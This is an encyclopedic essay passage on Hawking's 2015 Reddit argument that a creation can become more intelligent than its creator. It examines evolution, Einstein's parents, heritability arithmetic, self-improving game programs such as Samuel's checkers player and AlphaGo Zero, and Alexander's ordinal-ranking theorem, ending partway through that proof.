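# Hawking's 2015 Reddit argument that machines can become more intelligent than their makers

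## The question Hawking was asked and what he answered

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users about artificial intelligence (AI). One user had raised the idea that a creature, and so a machine, can never become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that a thing can clearly become more intelligent than its ancestors, and gave human evolution and Albert Einstein's family as examples. He then described how AI might improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. He made two claims of very different strength in his three-sentence reply, one about what is possible and the other about what might follow.

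Hawking (1942–2018) worked at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge, in *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942 - 2018*, credits him with discovering that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation. He reached a far wider public through popular books such as *A Brief History of Time*. Feltman (2015), previewing the session in *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, pointed out that AI was outside his field but added that he was good at getting people to listen.

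### How the session worked

An AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", is a Reddit session in which a guest answers questions from the public, normally live. Hawking had a motor neurone disease that had left him paralysed, and he could type a few words a minute at most. The moderators of r/science, Reddit's science forum, therefore split the event in two. Darrow (2015), in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, quoted their plan on 27 July, the day questions opened. Users would post questions and vote on them, Hawking would choose the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators would paste his written replies into the thread. Questions closed on the morning of 4 August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?*

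The thread drew more than 9,000 entries. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) describes them as questions. A WIRED press release, PR Newswire's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls them comments, which is probably more accurate, since people on Reddit also reply to each other and make jokes. The AMA was part of #maketechhuman, a publicity campaign WIRED ran with Nokia. Hawking's replies appeared on Thursday 8 October. CNN counted eleven, and Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* counted nine.

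Hawking had about ten weeks to choose questions and write his replies, so it is fair to read his remark about ancestors closely.

### His earlier statements on AI

Hawking's worries about AI were well known by then. He had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*, he was answering a question about his new speech software, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, wrote on 4 December that the interview had revived the debate over machines taking over from people. Hawking gave the Financial Times more of a reason for his concern. In the extract in Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he warns of a danger "in the not-too-distant future" if AI becomes able to design improvements to itself. He said that computers double in speed and memory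 every 18 months, while human genetic engineering would take about 18 years to bring any benefit.

In January 2015, Hawking signed an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists him among the signatories. The Reddit user later quoted the letter to him.

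Hawking had made his most careful argument about machines and brains the year before. In *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued from physics that something could compute better than a human brain. They reasoned that a brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and that no physical law forbids other arrangements from performing more advanced ones. The co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Independent ran the piece on 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas.

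The argument assumes that intelligence is a matter of computation. If it is, the conclusion holds. But Hawking and colleagues also wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", and their premise does not support that claim, because there may be a physical maximum even if brains fall well short of it. The argument also has a gap that bears directly on the Reddit exchange. A better arrangement of matter could exist in principle and yet be too hard for any human to find, so a person could accept all the physics and still believe that no creator ever produces anything more intelligent than itself.

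### The question and the three sentences

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) prints the exchange with both halves of the question. The user starts from the open letter's demand that AI systems do what people want, then asks two numbered questions. In the first, the user suggests, without quite endorsing the idea, that perhaps no creature can ever have "a higher intelligence than its creator". They ask whether Hawking agrees and, if he does, how AI could ever threaten the humans who created it. Everything else depends on this idea, called here the creator premise: no created thing can be more intelligent than what created it.

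In the second question, the questioner supposes that the premise is false and asks where Hawking would draw the line of "It's enough", and how smart people can make AI while ensuring that it does not overtake them.

Hawking's first sentence addresses the premise. "It's clearly possible for a something [sic] to acquire higher intelligence than its ancestors", he writes, and he gives two examples: humans are more intelligent than the ape-like creatures they evolved from, and Einstein was more intelligent than his mother and father. Here he claims only that this is possible, and he does not mention AI.

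The user wanted to cap AI's general intelligence somewhere below the human level. In the second sentence of his answer, Hawking instead bases the line on a single skill. He puts it at the point "where an AI becomes better than humans at AI design" and so can keep improving itself without human help. An AI might cross that line while it was still worse than people at many other things. The process he has in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. He does not explain how anyone would keep an AI from crossing the line, which was the real point of the user's last question.

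The third sentence gives the consequence. If AI crosses the line, "we may face an intelligence explosion", meaning a rapid growth in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement might cause. The idea was fifty years old. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking says we're going to get left in the dust* traces it to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom the 2014 article also cites. At the end of the process Hawking imagines "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Written out, with M for the machines, H for humans and S for snails, he is saying that

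M − H > H − S.

The comparison treats intelligence as a quantity on a single scale with comparable distances, and Hawking offers no such scale. It still conveys the size of the gap clearly enough. Such machines would count as a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Hawking uses the word "superintelligent" in another reply from the same session, where he says the danger of a superintelligent AI is its competence at pursuing goals that differ from human ones.

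The third sentence is also the most guarded, using both "if" and "may". Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main AI research association and a signatory of the same open letter, told Business Insider that computers could certainly become smarter than people, but that limits on information and computation apply to any system.

When another user asked whether his warnings concerned current systems or the distant future, Hawking chose the future but gave no date. He wrote that researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and that readers should distrust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not arrive in their lifetime. This was more cautious than what he had told the Financial Times. He still wanted safety research to start at once, because it might take decades.

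### How the press printed it

Much of the press printed a shorter version of the exchange, and some of the cuts changed the argument. WIRED's press release, which probably set the pattern, uses Hawking's first sentence as the reply to a new question, "Is it possible for machines to become smarter than their creators?" A second new question, about machines that become better than humans at designing themselves, introduces his third sentence. The release omits his middle sentence, although the second question covers most of its meaning. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking said we should be careful of AI* (2015) uses the same questions and divides the answer the same way. So does the preview by Feltman, who had obtained the answers before they went live. CNN kept the first question and reply but left out the intelligence explosion.

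Hawking's middle sentence was probably cut because it begins by referring to "the line you ask about", which makes no sense without the user's second question. World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* awkwardly keeps all three sentences under a new question that mentions no line.

The user asked about a creature and its creator in general terms, and Hawking answered the same way. The new wording adds "machines" to the question, which turns "It's clearly possible" into a flat statement that machines can surpass people, with two examples that involve no machines.

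Quartz went further, running the first and third sentences together without the one about AI design and inserting "(to AI)" after "If this happens". The word "this" then refers to becoming more intelligent than one's ancestors. A reader would conclude that an AI need only become smarter than its makers for there to be a risk of an intelligence explosion, whereas Hawking's condition was that it become better than they are at designing AI. Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking's AMA* made a similar cut but supplied the missing condition in square brackets.

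Other errors are plain slips. Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking*, a report for the Independent, reports Hawking as saying that "humans might become cleverer than their creators", though the next sentence makes it obvious that he meant machines. When Hawking died in 2018, the Daily Dot misdated the AMA to 2016 and said he had warned that machines could outstrip people "if we're not careful", a condition he never attached. HuffPost's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots* led with his answer on automation and inequality instead of his reply about creators.

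The remaining difference is the stray article in "for a something", which appears in Tegmark's copy, the press release, the World Economic Forum's summary and both Business Insider pieces. CNN, Quartz and Feltman have "for something". Editors delete a slip like this far more often than they add one, so "a something" was very likely in the text Hawking supplied. The meaning is the same either way.

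Tegmark's copy is the best record published outside Reddit because it is the only one with both halves of the user's question and all three sentences of the reply. Tegmark was not neutral, since he had written the 2014 article with Hawking, and Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which published the copy. But the World Economic Forum and the Business Insider piece that quotes Dietterich reproduce the reply word for word.

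### The form of the argument

The creator premise is that no created thing is more intelligent than its creator. Because this is a universal claim, a single creation more intelligent than its creator is enough to refute it. Hawking offers two cases. He needs neither a theory of intelligence nor evidence that creations commonly surpass their creators.

If one of the counterexamples works, the general premise is false, and the user's reason for thinking AI harmless fails too. A sceptic could still make the narrower claim that no machine can be more intelligent than its human designers, which neither apes nor Einstein's parents directly refute. But that claim would need its own support, since it could no longer rest on a general rule about creators. The evolutionary case also partly fills the gap in the argument from physics, because it shows a more capable arrangement of matter arising from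 a less capable one, with nobody clever enough to plan it.

Hawking's argument is weak where it replaces the user's word "creator" with "ancestors". Both his examples compare descendants with their ancestors. They count against the premise only if ancestry is a kind of creation, or if whatever supposedly limits a creator's work should also limit descendants. Hawking did not argue for either. Elsewhere in the session, a biologist suggested that AI need not compete as evolved species do, and Hawking agreed that a designed AI, unlike an evolved creature, could in principle have any goals. He thus treated the difference between design and evolution as relevant to a machine's goals but ignored it when discussing how intelligent a machine can be. The two positions are compatible, but the second needs evidence, most directly a case in which people deliberately built something that then outdid them.

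## Humans and their ancestors, Einstein and his parents

Each of Hawking's examples raises two questions: whether the facts are right, and whether an ancestor counts as a creator.

### The growth of the human brain

The facts of the evolutionary example are not in serious doubt. Humans share an ancestor with chimpanzees but did not descend from them, and biologists can estimate from DNA when the two lineages split. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* reviews earlier estimates, which varied considerably. In the 1960s, Sarich and Wilson assumed that some genetic changes arise at a nearly constant rate and arrived at about 5 million years. One later estimate was as low as 1.3 million.

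Fossil skulls show that brains in the human line grew fourfold over some seven million years. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest members of the line had brains of around 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes. The mean for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age and has fallen a little since. The seven-million-year period starts slightly before the genetic date for the split, so the fossil and genetic evidence do not quite agree.

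Brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml and still made sophisticated tools, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out. How a brain is organised matters too, and soft tissue rarely fossilises, so nobody can score the common ancestor's intelligence. But an animal with a brain smaller than a chimpanzee's was surely less intelligent than modern humans, and Hawking's argument requires only that difference.

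Natural selection can produce such a change without anyone planning it. Individuals differ in intelligence, partly because of their genes. If the cleverer ones leave slightly more surviving offspring, their genes become more common, and the next generation is slightly cleverer on average. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes then create new differences around the new average, and selection continues. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but the harmful ones tend to die out, while the rare useful ones spread.

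Researchers disagree about how steadily human brain size increased. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* stresses long periods with no growth and doubts that pressures within each species drove the trend. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated change within species from change between them across the whole human fossil record. They found that most of the growth took place within species and that it sped up in more recent lineages. Their result is probably the better guide, since they measured the disputed distinction. It also fits the idea that small gains accumulate in a breeding population.

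### Whether an ancestor is a creator

The obvious objection is that ape-like ancestors did not make humans the way an engineer makes a machine. They mated and raised their young without planning for a bigger brain. If "creator" means designer, they were not the creators of humans, and the example does not refute the premise that nothing can be more intelligent than its creator.

One reply is that natural selection, rather than our ancestors, created the human brain. Natural selection has no intelligence, so on this reading the gap in intelligence between maker and product is even wider than the one Hawking mentioned.

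Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, saw this implication in 1868 and thought it absurd. He summarized the theory as claiming that, even for a flawless mechanism, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Darwin, he wrote, had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". The philosopher Dennett (2009) took the title of *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* from MacKenzie's complaint, which he accepts as a fair description of the theory. He thinks MacKenzie understood Darwin well and was wrong only to be outraged. Dennett finds a similar inversion in the British computing pioneer Alan Turing's idea that a perfect computing machine does not have to know what arithmetic is. A pocket calculator, for example, gets its sums right although no part of it understands what a number is.

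A defender of the premise can reasonably refuse to call natural selection a creator, on the grounds that only a being with intentions creates, but the premise then has much less support. The usual reason for believing it is that intelligence has to come from somewhere, so a product can contain no more of it than its maker put in. John Locke argued for a stricter version in the seventeenth century, claiming that matter without thought could never produce a thinking being. If unguided evolution produced human minds, this intuition is false. The defender then has to explain why an intelligent maker should be subject to a limit that an unintelligent process is not. The explanation would also have to cover a maker who sets up variation and selection and lets them run, as animal breeders do and as AI developers do in their own way when they train a program.

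The reply works only for people who accept that evolution was unguided. Someone who believes God directed it can still accept the premise, because God would be more intelligent than the humans he made.

If "creator" means anything that gives rise to something else, evolution refutes the premise that a creator can't produce something more intelligent than itself. If it means only a deliberate designer, evolution is not a counterexample, but it removes the main reason to expect designers to have this limit.

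### What evolution says about difficulty

Some people go further and argue that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find versions of this argument in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which was known to be possible from birds, bats and insects long before people built aircraft. Hawking did not make this argument in his reply, but readers can easily read it into what he wrote.

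The trouble is that the evidence comes from a biased sample. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. Every civilisation that asks the question, in either world, will look back and find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed have nobody on them to ask. In terms of probability,

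P(we find that we evolved | easy) = P(we find that we evolved | hard) = 1,

so the observation leaves the odds between the two worlds exactly where they were.

This result depends on how an observer should reason about being an observer, which philosophers have not settled. The calculation above follows the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. Under the rival self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours theories on which more observers exist. Since the easy world contains 10^1000 times as many planets with beings like us, it becomes 10^1000 times more likely than before, and almost no contrary evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will balk at drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data. The assumption also implies that infinitely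 many observers like us certainly exist, provided one initially gives that idea any nonzero probability.

Anyone who prefers the self-sampling assumption needs evidence that the bias does not affect, and other animals provide some. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own line, but they need not find it in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. These cases make it less likely that learning, memory or tool use was the hard part of evolving human intelligence. The step from an elephant's abilities to a human's may still have been hard, since only one surviving species has taken it. All these animals may also have inherited the result of a lucky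 accident in their wormlike ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should raise our confidence in human-level AI somewhat, though it remains consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to copy evolution by simulating it. They assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution, simulated in one year. That would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10^16. An engineer could skip much of the work, because a great deal of natural selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and selection often went against intelligence when a bigger brain used too much energy. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders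 of magnitude. Their figures apply only to simulating evolution, and engineers are free to use other methods.

None of this weakens Hawking's actual claim. A feat that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 is still possible.

### Einstein's parents

The second example is less certain than it sounds. The main source is a 1924 biographical sketch by Einstein's younger sister Maja, published in the Einstein Papers. She writes that their father Hermann showed "a marked inclination for mathematics" and would have liked to study it, but his own father had a large family to support and could not pay, so Hermann became a merchant. Maja wonders whether this potential, "left fallow in the father", developed all the more strongly in the son. She also writes that Hermann examined every question from all sides before deciding, which did not help him in business. The electrical firm he ran in Munich with his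 brother Jakob, an engineer who designed his own dynamo, did steadily worse.

Maja writes in the Einstein Papers that their mother, Pauline, had "sound native wit", played the piano splendidly and had great patience, as her elaborate needlework showed. Maja recorded these family memories after both parents had died and Albert had become world famous, and they contain at least one error. She says that Pauline married at 17, but the dates in the Einstein Papers' own biography indicate that she was 18.

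There are no measurements to check these impressions against. Hermann died in October 1902, three years before Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test, and no test score is known for Pauline or Albert. Albert clearly achieved more than his parents, but part of the difference may be due to opportunity, since he got the scientific education that Hermann had wanted.

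Einstein himself gave heredity little credit for his ideas. According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, shortly before his death he attributed them to curiosity, obsession and perseverance, and added: "Exploration of my ancestors therefore leads nowhere." The magazine does not say where he wrote this. Mental Floss' *15 Relatively Brilliant Albert Einstein Quotes* traces a shorter remark, that he had no special talents and was "only passionately curious", to a 1952 letter to his biographer Carl Seelig. The shorter version does not mention ancestors, so the wording about them is less certain. If Einstein really had no special talent, Hawking's example would fail because there would be no gap in intelligence between him and his parents, but few people have taken his modesty that literally.

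### What parents can expect

Even without test scores, the way traits run in families is a good reason to think that Hawking was right about the Einsteins.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that comes from genetic differences. The calculations below use narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the genetic effects that simply add together and so pass predictably from parent to child. Ecoffet's *Why didn't Einstein's descendants inherit his IQ?* gives a range from 50% to more than 70% for IQ. He was an engineer writing on Quora, so his figures are only a rough guide.

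Here is an example with invented but convenient numbers. Suppose that intelligence scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that heritability is 0.5, that people choose partners without regard to intelligence, and that growing up in the same home does not make relatives more alike. If the two parents average P, their child's expected score is

100 + 0.5 × (P − 100).

Parents who average 110 can expect a child at 105. This is regression to the mean: the children of exceptional parents are, on average, closer to the population average than their parents are. It happens because part of what made the parents exceptional was not heritable. Individual children still vary widely around the expected value, partly because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Their standard deviation is

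√(15² − 0.5² × 15²/2) ≈ 14,

which is nearly as wide as the spread in the whole population.

| Parents' average | Expected score of child | Children above parents' average | Children above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.07% |
| 110 | 105 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 120 | 8% | 4% |

In this example, about 30% of all children score higher than both of their parents. Being smarter than one's parents is therefore common, and becomes rare only when the parents are exceptional. The pattern is the same with heritability raised to 0.7. In that case, 41% of children outscore parents who average 110, and 18% outscore parents who average 140.

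Under the same assumptions, the parents of people who score 145 average about 111, and about 98% of people with that score outscore both parents. So if Einstein was anywhere near as exceptional as his work suggests, he was very probably smarter than Hermann and Pauline, even if Maja was right about her father's gift for mathematics. His sons also fit the pattern, since neither was as exceptional as he was. The Walrus describes the elder, Hans Albert, as a successful engineer and the younger, Eduard, as a first-rate student.

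### Why selection adds up and a lucky birth does not

A gifted child does not start a trend of rising intelligence in the family. Suppose that a person who scores 145 and all their descendants have children with partners of average intelligence. Under the same assumptions, the expected scores are about 111 for a child, 106 for a grandchild and 103 for a great-grandchild. From the child onward, the advantage halves with each generation as the genes behind it mix with everyone else's.

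Selection works on the whole population, and plant and animal breeders predict its effect with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

gain per generation = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the gap between the average of those who become parents and the average of their whole generation. If only some people have children, and those people average 110 in a population that averages 100, the differential is 10 and the next generation averages 105. The children have regressed towards the old mean, but the population mean is now 105, and it stays there if selection stops. If selection continues at the same strength, the next three generations average 110, 115 and 120. After ten generations the average person scores 150, higher than nearly anyone in the original population, provided heritable variation does not run out.

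The differential can be tiny over evolutionary time. A rise in brain volume from 350 to 1,499 ml in seven million years, with 25 years per generation, averages about 0.004 ml per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents in each generation needed brains only 0.008 ml larger than average. Real growth was much less steady, but the calculation shows how little selection is needed over some 280,000 generations.

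Hawking's two examples are therefore connected. Every step in the evolution of the brain began with children who differed a little from their parents, as Einstein did, and some of those differences accumulated through selection. Einstein's birth shows a single step without the accumulation. He belonged to the same species as his parents and inherited the same basic brain plan, so his case is not evidence that offspring can fall outside the range of human intelligence.

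If having a child counts as creating one, Einstein's example refutes the premise that nothing can be more intelligent than its creator, as do millions of ordinary families whose children are more intelligent than their parents. But parents do not design their child's mind, and Hermann and Pauline Einstein could not have explained how to build one, so the example does not apply to the narrower claim that nothing can be more intelligent than its designer.

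## Programs that outplay the people who wrote them

Programmers do design their programs, so a program that outplays its programmer is direct evidence against the claim that nothing can be more capable than its designer. Hawking did not use this example, though it is the closest to the user's question and people had argued about it since the 1940s.

### Two early answers to the creator premise

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed five reasons people gave for denying that a machine could be intelligent. The last was that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its creator's. Turing compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. He wrote that the teacher would be pleased the teaching had worked, but would not claim the discoveries without having taught them to the pupil. The teacher would have had a rough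 idea of what the pupil might do, without foreseeing the details.

Pupils do surpass their teachers. But a pupil starts with a brain that the teacher did not make, and a defender of the premise can reply that a machine has no equivalent. Answering that reply requires explaining how a machine could gain an ability its designer lacks.

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied feedback in brains and machines, offered an explanation of how a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He imagined a weak player who wants his son to become champion. The father does not know good moves to show the boy, but he can teach him the rules, which he knows as well as a grandmaster does. He can then have the boy vary his play at random, keep whatever tends to win, drop whatever tends to lose, and vary again from there. The father needs to recognise only checkmate, not good moves.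 A machine could do the same with a source of random variation and a record of its wins and losses. This is selection, as in the evolution of the brain, except that somebody sets it up on purpose.

Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had helped build one of the first American computers, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random moves, since shuffling a list of moves doesn't show which are good. The information comes from the results of play. A game that ends in a win or a loss can supply at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Finding the best of 1,000 ways of playing takes about ten bits, because 2^10 ≈ 1,000, and so at least about ten games. In practice it takes many more, since weaker methods sometimes win. But the amount of information available does not depend on how well the program's author plays.

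The boy's progress depends on his opponents. If he plays only his father, he will eventually win every game, and from then on he can't use the results to judge which of his methods is better. He needs stronger opponents, or one who improves as he does.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, built a program with an opponent of that kind. He chose checkers because its rules are simpler than those of chess. He had the first learning version running in 1955, showed it on television in February 1956, and described his experiments in IBM's research journal in 1959.

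The program looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 where there were captures to follow. It gave each position it reached a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x measures some feature of the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each w is the weight on that feature. It then worked backwards to a move, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

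The program learned by adjusting its weights. Samuel played two copies of it, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Alpha compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and changed its weights to shrink the difference. Beta's weights stayed fixed until Alpha beat it, and then Beta copied Alpha's. This is an early form of self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself.

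Samuel began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features and gave them equal weights. His program, Alpha, played extremely poorly for the first seven games. Fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

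Samuel had supplied the rules, the aim and a list of features that he thought might matter. He did not know the right weights, or even which features helped and which hurt. In a second series of games, the program reversed the signs of many of the initial weights after 13 or 14 games because they were wrong. Samuel also chose not to improve its game with standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play.

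The program is a real counterexample, but only in checkers, and it had a low standard to beat. After 28 games it still had not learned to win the basic ending of two kings against one. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against a later version. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program's ideas a milestone in AI but adds that the program never lived up to the claims made for it. Many researchers wrongly thought checkers was solved and ignored it for 25 years.

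### Wiener and Samuel disagree

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the checkers program as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He wrote that the checkers machines became markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, slightly longer than Samuel's own figure. People who had played them told him that the machines showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

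Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. He pointed out that a machine can outperform people at a task through speed and precision alone, without exceeding their intelligence. He worried mainly about control, because people might not fully understand what a machine was doing until it was far too late to stop it.

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had used Samuel's program, which had learned to outplay Samuel, to attack this saying, so it is odd that Samuel defended it. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has most of the passage, and Pessimists Archive includes four words missing there, "Wiener to the contrary".

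Samuel was writing about intentions, which mostly explains the oddity. He argued that whatever a machine seems to want is either what its programmer wanted or something derived from that by the programmer's rules. His checkers paper describes a program that could improve its skill by learning but could not change its goal, because Samuel himself had fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have become better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

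Wiener was right about skill, however. Samuel put in the rules and a learning method, and the program produced weights that he did not know. If we say he also "put in" the weights, because they followed from his instructions and the games played, then the saying no longer limits what a machine can do. Similarly, a person can write out Euclid's axioms on a page without knowing most of the theorems that follow from them.

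Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an older paper of Wiener's and called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". But he also criticised Wiener for once treating tasks as impossible for computers when they were only difficult.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, surpassed every human player, while Samuel's program had surpassed one programmer. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it learned. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating games between strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself.

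The program uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable weights. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in training, the program used the network to search 1,600 simulated continuations, which gave a better choice of move than the network could make alone. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the game's result. The improved network made the next searches stronger.

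After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

This closely resembles Ashby's example of the father and son. The programmers gave the program the rules and a way to learn, and it gained its knowledge of Go from wins and losses against an opponent that was always as strong as it was. No member of the team could have beaten Lee, let alone the program that beat him.

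AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while its programmers could also design AlphaGo Zero. A sceptic may therefore object that no game-playing program refutes the creator premise, and this is fair if the premise concerns general intelligence. But the premise then needs a new justification, because the idea that an ability can only come from a maker who already has it would also rule out AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play.

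### Learning from weaker players

AlphaGo Zero saw no human games, but a program that learns only by imitating people can sometimes outplay them too. The creator premise might seem more likely to hold for such a program, since everything it knows about a game comes from the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in records of chess games, and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. Separate models trained on players rated no higher than 1,000 and 1,300 surpassed those limits, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not.

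The improvement comes from how the model picks its moves. It learns a probability p for each move, and a setting called the temperature, T, then changes the probabilities:

new probability of a move = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all moves).

At T = 1, the model plays with the same mixture of good and bad moves as the people it copied. As T falls towards zero, it plays the most popular move more and more often.

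Suppose weak players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and make each of three blunders 20% of the time. At T = 1 the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 57% at T = 0.5 and to more than 99% at T = 0.1. In effect, the players vote on every move, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among different moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect, and their chess experiments supported the proof.

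The method fails when people make the same mistake. If the 60% who go wrong all choose one blunder, a model with its temperature lowered to 0.1 plays the best move less than 2% of the time. Stronger players' errors are less varied, which is probably why the third model did not surpass its players. Voting also cannot find a good move that no player makes, whereas self-play can. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero about how far a machine can surpass people, but it shows that a model trained only to imitate players can play better than all of them.

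### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

A newer case comes from research instead of games. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of its models found the core of the result with no human input. 3-SAT is the standard computer science problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2^n possible settings to try. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method must take time that grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's AI refuted it separately the same month. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reported that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers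 posted simpler proofs within days.

The model's makers had no such algorithm to give it. But they had trained it on a great deal of human writing, so it learned far more from people than AlphaGo Zero did. It resembles Turing's pupil, who learns from a teacher and then discovers something the teacher did not know.

### A theorem on the other side

The strongest formal support for the creator premise comes from two papers by the logician Samuel Allen Alexander. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proved that under certain conditions a creator always ranks above its creation. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) gave a simpler version of the proof.

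The ranking uses ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers, and ω + 1 comes next. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. One that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints also stands for an ordinal, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than all of theirs.

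An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal for which it knows a valid name. Alexander argues that this captures something of intelligence, because any agent can mechanically repeat a familiar trick for naming larger ordinals but needs a new idea to get further. He does not present it as the only correct measure, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better label.

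Now suppose that X creates Y, that X knows Y's code, and that X knows Y to be truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof goes as follows. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every name for an ordinal that Y would ever come up with. X does not have to run P. Because Y is truthful, all those names are valid, so by definition P is a valid name too, and X knows it. But P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those Y can name, which is exactly Y's rank. X therefore knows a name for Y's rank, and its own rank must be higher:

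rank of X > ordinal named by P = rank of Y.

No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a line of such creators, each making the next without help, must end after finitely many steps.

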